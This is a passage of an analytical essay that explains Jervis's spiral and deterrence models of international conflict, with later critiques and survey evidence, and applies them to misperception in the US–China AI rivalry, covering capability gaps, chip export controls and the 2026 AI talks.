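A mistake by one side is enough to do great damage. If only the first state overestimates by 50%, the race still settles, but at 55 for that state and 45 for the other, which counted correctly.

However, the size of the arsenals is not enough to tell which model applies. Suppose the second state ignores its rival's arms (l = 0) and arms purely out of ambition (h = 5). With no overestimates, both states again settle at 5, as they did when both were reacting to each other. The first state could get evidence of its rival's motives by cutting its arms to 2 and staying there. A frightened rival would come down to 0.8 × 2 + 1 = 2.6, while the ambitious one would stay at 5. But an ambitious rival might use its advantage before the first state could rearm.

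### How concessions lead to war

In the deterrence model, a defender makes concessions to an aggressor, hoping to satisfy it. The aggressor believes its threats produced the concessions, so it makes new demands with new threats. When the defender finally decides to resist, the aggressor does not believe its warning, goes too far and sets off a war. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the defender wrongly expects concessions to improve the aggressor's behaviour, and the aggressor wrongly expects the defender to keep giving way.

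The deterrence model is narrower than deterrence theory. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, identified the restrictive assumptions that the model adds. It assumes that the adversary badly wants to expand, shares few interests with the defender, understands that the defender only wants to keep what it has, and takes concessions as weakness. It also assumes that a retreat on one issue damages the defender's credibility on others, which is why believers in the model may want to stand firm over places of little value. In the spiral model, the adversary does not understand that the defender is peaceful, and that misunderstanding drives the conflict.

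The two models therefore call for opposite remedies. In the spiral model's account of 1914, German leaders feared encirclement, and their naval programme pushed Britain closer to France and Russia, which seemed to confirm the fear. More threats would have frightened Germany further, and reassurance might have helped. Britain and France tried reassuring Hitler at Munich, but he still attacked Poland a year later, despite their guarantee to Poland.

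Neither case fits its model neatly. Jervis thought that only war could have stopped Hitler, so the 1930s are better evidence that concessions failed than that threats would have worked. Some historians argue that Germany wanted to expand in 1914 and provoked the war on purpose. Glaser replied that this refutes the spiral model only if they also show that Germany's interest in war did not come from insecurity. That is hard to show, because the search for safety can be used to justify almost any expansion. Jervis quoted the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he found a new region to guard in order to protect "the gateways of India", which kept moving further from India.

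### Telling the models apart

For Jervis, the choice between threats and reassurance depended chiefly on whether the adversary was an aggressor or a status quo state. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout describes more specific conditions that make concessions safer or more dangerous. An aggressor that knows its own aims will assume that others know them too and infer weakness from any concession. A state that has forgotten its past aggression, as the handout describes Germany under Wilhelm II, may see firmness as an unprovoked attack, so concessions to it may be safer. Concessions are also safer when the demand is legitimate, or when the state making it sincerely thinks so. They are more dangerous when the adversary is strong, because it is more likely to think its threats won them, and when they give it something that helps it take more. The Czech borderlands contained the country's main fortifications,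 so ceding them gave Hitler the means to make further demands, even though many in Britain thought this one fair.

A government often cannot settle these questions in time. Jervis suggested that it then choose policies that allow for either model being right. His 1978 article explains that the availability of such policies depends on whether attack or defence has the military advantage, and on whether others can tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

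| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The most dangerous case: states that want safety acquire the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike early | The security dilemma remains, but states can be safe without greatly endangering others |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | States can show peaceful aims through what they buy, but aggression may pay | The safest case: states can protect themselves without alarming others |

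When offensive and defensive arms can be told apart, a state's purchases are evidence of its intentions. Fixed fortifications protect a state against an aggressor without frightening a peaceful neighbour, so building them is good policy under both models. Purchases are weaker evidence when attack has the advantage, because a state that only wants safety may then buy offensive arms too.

A state that can survive a mistake has time to wait for better evidence. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself before acting, because the sea protected it. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor revealed itself, so it insisted on a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

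Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the security dilemma, that it does not vary with military conditions in this way, and that it almost always leads them to compete. If so, a better choice of weapons offers much less hope than Jervis thought.

### What the models leave out

Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* also criticised the book as vague, complaining that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of and that this had held back later research. Some spirals involve no misperception. A state may know that its weapons will frighten others but see no other way to be safe, which Van Evera calls a tragedy. Other spirals are blunders. Kaiser Wilhelm II and Japan's Tojo threatened other states because they wrongly believed that threats produce compliance, while the United States, as its troops approached the Yalu in 1950, did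 not realise that it was threatening a vital Chinese interest. Leaders can avoid such blunders by learning that states usually resist threats, by studying what others care about and by being honest about their own country's past, but these steps would not resolve the tragic kind.

Jervis's hypotheses can explain the blunders but not the tragedies, in which leaders may be reasoning well. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* similarly describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model.

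Glaser questioned the division of adversaries into aggressors and status quo states. He asked separately whether a state is greedy, meaning it wants to expand for reasons other than safety, and whether it is insecure. The deterrence model applies to greedy states that feel secure, and the spiral model to insecure states that are not greedy. Neither model covers a state that is both greedy and insecure. Threats strong enough to restrain such a state may make it more fearful, while concessions meant to reassure it may encourage its greed. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser wrote that the usual prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, while for an insecure one "the solution is not so simple".

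Two analysts could agree on how much the Soviet Union wanted to expand and still recommend different policies, because one thought it was frightened and the other did not. This weakens Jervis's 1968 claim that the spiral and deterrence camps were divided by their views of Soviet intentions. Glaser added that a defender's military policy can also work by shifting the balance of power between factions inside the adversary, without changing any individual's mind.

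### Experiments in the United States and China

Surveys can test whether people reason as the spiral model requires. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel experiments on the American and Chinese publics using data from 2016. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a US Army War College monograph, gives the fullest description of the results among the sources used here. Respondents considered conflicts set in the South China Sea and Hawaii. In both countries, they attributed defensive motives to their own side and offensive motives to the other. Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than American respondents judged Chinese intentions.

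The researchers also tested perspective taking by asking some respondents to think about the other side's perceptions before choosing a response. Americans who did so became more willing to answer de-escalation with de-escalation. Chinese respondents became more inclined to escalate when the other side de-escalated, because they saw de-escalation as a sign of weakness. Perspective taking can give people a reason to reassure a rival they imagine as frightened, or to press their advantage over one they imagine as calculating, as the deterrence model would predict. The experiment could not establish which group understood the other better.

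American opinion of China has hardened since 2016. The share of Americans who called China an enemy reached 42% in 2024, and Abbe suggests that Americans might now respond more as the Chinese respondents did. Abbe argues more broadly that competition makes an accurate view of the other side more valuable but also encourages the biases that prevent one. In one study, students in Zhejiang province who took their partner's perspective sent the partner more money in a cooperative game and less in a competitive one.

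Other evidence is more encouraging. In a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, pairs in which both people took the other's perspective reached more peaceful outcomes. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* reports that empathy across borders increases support for international agreements, although party loyalty weakens the effect. Abbe recommends that officials look for information that could prove their assumptions wrong, which is sensible because Landau-Wells found that effort alone did not make people accurate.

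Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested four other supposed remedies in parallel American and Chinese surveys in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about the difference between offensive and defensive arms, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, or how each side's fears feed the other's. None easily reduced the sense of threat. This is better evidence about persuasion than about Jervis's 1978 theory, since reading about defensive weapons is very different from watching a rival replace its offensive weapons with defensive ones.

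People may also favour deterrence before weighing any evidence. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that people who rely on intuition favour retaliation and standing firm, while those who think carefully tend towards diplomacy. They found support in an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, a large analysis of texts by American foreign policy elites in the Cold War and a case study of President Reagan. Firmness would have been the better response in 1938, so such intuitions can be correct. But leaders who must decide quickly may apply the deterrence model to frightened states as readily as to aggressors.

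Most of this research concerns ordinary citizens. Kertzer's comparison of elites and the public, described earlier, suggests that a bias found in a survey may well exist in a cabinet too. But a survey cannot predict what a particular government will do, because that depends partly on its advisers. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer, Min and Schub, 2024) examined 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to make conflictual choices when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views.

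Public attitudes can also affect leaders directly, by making it politically risky to back down. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, used a 2015 survey experiment in China to test ways a leader might justify concessions in a territorial crisis. Approval rose above the baseline when the leader accepted United Nations mediation or cited the harm conflict would do to China's development. It fell below the baseline when the leader backed down in response to American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks. If Chinese leaders care about such reactions, an American threat could make concessions harder for them even when neither government has misread the other.

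## Misperception in the AI rivalry between the United States and China

People who speak of an "AI race" between the United States and China often conflate three claims: that China is close to the United States in AI ability, that it seeks decisive superiority, and that it is reacting to what Americans do. Each can be true without the others. A country may be close behind its rival but mainly want to sell software, or far behind but want to dominate. It may also develop AI mainly for domestic reasons rather than in response to its rival.

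### How close China is

Estimates of the American lead in AI differ by a factor of about three. In June 2026 David Sacks, a former chief White House adviser on AI, put it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, put it at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

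These figures cover only AI models, and the gap may be quite different in other areas. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US lead in military use may be smaller than its lead in models. Graylin wrote that the American armed forces can take more than a year to certify a model, while Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. If certification takes a year, a six-month lead in models gives the military little advantage.

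Americans have wrongly believed before that a rival was ahead. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many expected it soon to have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting of mass production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. Intelligence analysts had estimated what Soviet factories could build, with little evidence of what they were building. The Americans were actually ahead, and by September 1961 satellite photographs had helped persuade the analysts that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States.

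The belief that China is close to the United States in AI has better support than the missile gap had, because anyone can download and test many Chinese models. The missile gap is a better precedent for claims about systems that outsiders cannot test. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have very good systems it has not revealed. The missile gap is also a reason for caution about forecasts based on capacity. Graylin, who thinks Washington exaggerates the race, still cites China's new power stations and its share of the world's AI researchers as signs of future strength. Like the estimates of Soviet factories, these figures show only what a country could build.

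Rivals cannot judge an AI model's capability from satellite photographs, which they could use to count missile launchers. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, presents opposing views on how much this uncertainty matters. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's abilities, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the danger, because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's proposal also requires rivals to be open with each other, which a close race discourages.

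### Whether it seeks superiority

Many in Washington believe that the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting, perhaps permanent advantage. Graylin calls this a misdiagnosis because AI development has no endpoint, competitors copy each other quickly, and even the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. While the United States pursues AGI, Graylin argues, China is putting cheap, "good enough" AI to work across its economy.

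China's behaviour is weaker evidence of its aims than Graylin suggests. A country short of advanced chips would concentrate on applications that need little computing power whether or not it wanted superiority in AI. A better test would be whether China still concentrates on those applications when it has enough chips to pursue superiority.

American aims are easier to read. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described the United States as racing for global dominance in AI, and President Trump has said that the main thing is to beat China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A Chinese official who concludes that Washington wants to stay ahead is reading it correctly. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that Beijing also hears such talk, which is aimed at American regulators and security officials. If Chinese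 leaders accept that the losers face permanent subjugation, they have good reason to catch up or to try to stop the technology altogether.

A false belief about superiority could be dangerous. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect its systems, and the attacker could never rehearse the attack. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that thought its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it might attack first, even if it was wrong.

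### Whether China is reacting to the United States

The best evidence that each side reacts to the other comes from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Zeng's *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), the chatbot's success made China anxious about losing ground to the United States and threats to its ideology and regime. China regulated generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, while advancing its own. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then caused similar anxiety in the United States. In *A Reshaped World*, scholars at China's Huaqiao University also argued that leadership in AI would affect the distribution of world power.

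Only part of this apparent spiral comes from fear of American power. A government that censors political speech would worry about a chatbot that discusses politics freely, even one from a friendly country. The causes are also hard to separate because Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so Chinese leaders were responding to both at once.

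### One planner or many

Under Hypothesis 9, each government should overestimate how unified the other is. Graylin believes Washington makes this mistake, and describes Chinese AI companies as fierce competitors with different businesses. Z.AI earns most of its revenue by installing systems on clients' premises, while MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad. The companies also had their own reasons for releasing open weights, the numerical values that allow anyone to run a model. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud services, and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. Graylin adds that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025.

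Graylin concedes that the Chinese state can direct even independent companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, and that it has recently pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips. American fears may therefore rest on what Beijing could order companies to do, which is more reasonable than fearing an imagined master plan.

In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis, Kot (2025) argues that how easily outsiders can tell civilian technology from military technology depends on both the technology and the country that has it. Telling them apart is harder where private companies are subordinate to the state and where civilian and military industries are closely integrated. Since the 1990s the United States had approved exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly help China's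 armed forces. As Xi Jinping's government drew companies and the military closer together, American officials found that distinction harder to apply and moved toward restrictions on the whole country. Kot warns that a single case cannot establish the theory. The thesis explains why Americans became more suspicious, but it does not show that their suspicions were correct.

If Kot is right, technical fixes will not be enough. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same RAND and Perry World House collection, propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. This could show which systems are military today, but it would not reassure an American official who expects Beijing to take over civilian systems in a crisis.

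Chinese observers can make the same mistake about the United States. Washington lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, while tightening other controls. AsiaOne reported that Bessent spoke of differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, then played them down. This mixture of favours and threats can look calculated from Beijing, but it may partly reflect an argument between departments.

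### How each side reads the chip controls

American officials said the 2022 export controls were defensive. The Commerce Department argued that the Chinese military used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo denied wanting to separate the two economies, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen later denied wanting to stifle China's modernisation. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance.

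Public accusations do not prove what Chinese leaders believe, but this one was plausible. Kot quotes one analyst who thought the controls would cost China far more than the stated military concerns justified, and an industry expert who said that such rules would have seemed an act of war a few years earlier. If Western observers doubted the official explanation, American officials could not safely assume that Beijing would accept it. Hypothesis 12 warns against that assumption. And if Washington had economic motives as well as military ones, Beijing's reading was partly right.

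The H200 chip shows how hard it is to tell who is reacting to whom. China required its companies to get approval before buying it, and in the spring of 2026 Graylin cited remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that none had been sold. In November Bessent still saw few orders and attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. Hypothesis 11 would predict Bessent's explanation, because it places the cause inside China and leaves out the American controls that made foreign chips an unreliable supply. But China had announced ambitious plans for domestic chips in its Made in China 2025 programme, seven years before the 2022 controls, so the controls probably made an existing policy more urgent.

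In November 2026 the Commerce Department went further and restricted chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The rule requires licences when a centre supplies them with a significant amount, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Rented computers abroad are a poor place for secret military work, so Beijing may see the rule as further evidence that Washington wants to hold back China's economy. An American official could answer that a Chinese company can train a model abroad and then give it to the army at home. Both readings are reasonable and equally consistent with the rule.

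### The case for deterrence

The rivalry may also rest on conflicts of interest that mutual understanding would not remove. China claims Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and has not ruled out taking it by force. Better AI could help either side in a war over the island. Axios reported that American officials and legislators fear China will use AI to improve its surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions. Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were already being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

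The two countries also have a political conflict. Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics* argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants AI that shares its ideology and tightens its hold on power, and that the spread of Chinese AI abroad brings censorship and risks to data. Dark Reading's *In the AI Race With China, Don't Forget About Security* similarly argues that China could use American technology for military or repressive purposes if that technology spreads unchecked. Zeng's account of how Chinese leaders see ChatGPT supports part of this argument. If ChatGPT does threaten the Party's control of information, Chinese leaders understood it correctly, and American assurances of goodwill would not help.

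On this view, a government does not need to be sure that China is aggressive before it restricts chips. As with the arms purchases discussed under Hypothesis 8, a modest chance of a very large loss can justify a costly precaution. Graylin, a critic of the present controls, accepts that some could give the United States time to adapt and coordinate with its allies in a war, and that officials may have intelligence the public has not seen.

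Attacks on an AI programme are harder to deter than an invasion. Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack on a country's AGI programme: protect the facilities so that an attack would fail, threaten retaliation, or offer benefits that make peace more attractive. Threats work badly against sabotage or a cyberattack if the victim cannot prove who did it. A victim that guesses will probably blame the rival it already suspects, which makes misperception a problem for deterrence as well.

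The evidence for deterrence is strongest on what China could do with AI and what the Party wants at home, and weaker on whether China would use a lead to attack. Chip controls may increase the fear that makes China compete, so even a policy based on a correct view of Chinese ambition can make the rivalry worse.

### The talks of 2026

The two governments have begun to discuss these dangers. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would be useful partly for what they revealed about China's progress and vulnerabilities. If Chinese officials think the Americans have come mainly to gather intelligence, they will probably reveal less.

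During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the presidents agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government made clear which incidents the channel would cover. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's English list of the same agreements uses "AI".

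Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on remote access took effect. An observer in Beijing who assumes that American actions follow a single plan might take the timing as a message, though it could have been a coincidence of administrative scheduling. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the leaders' opposing positions that day. Xi's call for cooperation fits both models, because a country that is behind gains from slowing its rival whether it acts from fear or ambition.

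The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. An automatic system that shoots down a drone would break the first version but probably not the second. Without a written text, each government can believe that the other has accepted its own version, and may later mistake an honest difference in interpretation for cheating. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

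### Jervis's safeguards

In 1968, Jervis proposed five safeguards that he thought would reduce misperception but not eliminate it. He warned that they would take resources from other work and increase internal disagreement.

Decision-makers should first know that their beliefs affect how they interpret events. Two officials may both think the reason for the lack of Chinese orders for the H200 is obvious, even though the one who thinks China is frightened sees protection against being cut off and the one who thinks it is aggressive sees preparation for a war in which American supplies would stop.

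Leaders should also distrust irrational consistency, in which unconnected opinions all favour the same policy, as happened in Finland in 1939. In the AI debate, someone may believe that China is close behind, that it wants dominance, that chip controls work and that they cost little. But China's closeness is, if anything, a reason to doubt that the controls work. Graylin's opinions all favour the opposite policy: the decisive advantage may be illusory, denying China chips backfires, sensible regulation would not slow American companies and cooperation would benefit both countries. Either set of opinions could be right, but people who hold one should check each opinion separately.

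The third safeguard is to say in advance what evidence would count for and against a belief. The table does this for three kinds of Chinese behaviour.

| Observation | If China mainly fears the United States (spiral model) | If China seeks dominance (deterrence model) | Is it diagnostic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stockpiles chips | It expects to lose its supply | It wants to keep working through a conflict it may start | Hardly |
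| It releases the weights of its best models | It wants users, and less dependence on American systems | It should keep its best models secret, unless it wants others to depend on them | Somewhat, if the state made the choice |
| It hides its military uses of AI | It conceals its weaknesses from a stronger rival | It conceals its preparations | Hardly |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks ambition and fear are equally likely to explain China's behavior. If an ambitious China would stockpile chips with probability 0.95 and a frightened one with probability 0.9, seeing a stockpile should raise the observer's belief in ambition only from 50% to 51%. If an ambitious China would release the weights of its best models with probability 0.3 and a frightened one with probability 0.6, a release should lower that belief from 50% to 33%. But if companies release models to win customers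 whatever the state wants, a release is equally likely under either motive and the belief should stay at 50%. Americans would want others to reason the same way about the United States, since its leading companies keep their best models closed largely to make money.

Better evidence would come from choices that are harder for one kind of state to make than for the other. If Chinese companies caught up and Beijing then ordered them to stop releasing their best models, observers would have reason to think an ambitious plan more likely, though fear of misuse could also explain the order. If Beijing quickly reported an embarrassing accident through the new incident channel, that would count somewhat against the deterrence model. Observers can learn little from a promise to keep humans in control, because leaders of any kind want to command their own weapons.

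Jervis's fourth safeguard is to keep careers and agencies from depending on one image of a rival. He argued that the CIA had developed a view of the Cold War that made its own spying and subversion essential, in response to former director Allen Dulles's claim that the agency was not tied to any policy. Graylin says that the loudest believers in a decisive AI advantage are laboratories and investors who want light regulation and public money. Chinese chipmakers gain when Beijing thinks American supplies are unreliable. Critics of the race have interests and habits too, and someone who spent decades building businesses across both countries may see the benefits of cooperation more readily.

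The last safeguard is to appoint devil's advocates who look for evidence supporting unpopular views. In 1962, several ships bound for Cuba had unusually large hatches and rode high in the water because they were carrying something bulky but light, probably missiles. Jervis thought that only someone trying to prove that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice these details. In the AI rivalry, an American analyst could be assigned to look for evidence that a Chinese move was defensive, and a Chinese analyst to do the same for an American chip rule.

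In group experiments by Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne (2022), diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones, which challenges this idea. It is therefore doubtful that a president can correct a hawkish bias simply by consulting a wider range of people. Jervis also warned that the ordinary variety of opinion in a large organisation would often not be enough. A devil's advocate could still work, because someone in that role has a specific case to prove and time to search the evidence for support, which a varied membership alone does not provide. Jervis expected advocates to do better if they believed their case and had a stake in it. In a tense rivalry, though, officials who sincerely argue that the other side is only frightened may risk their careers.
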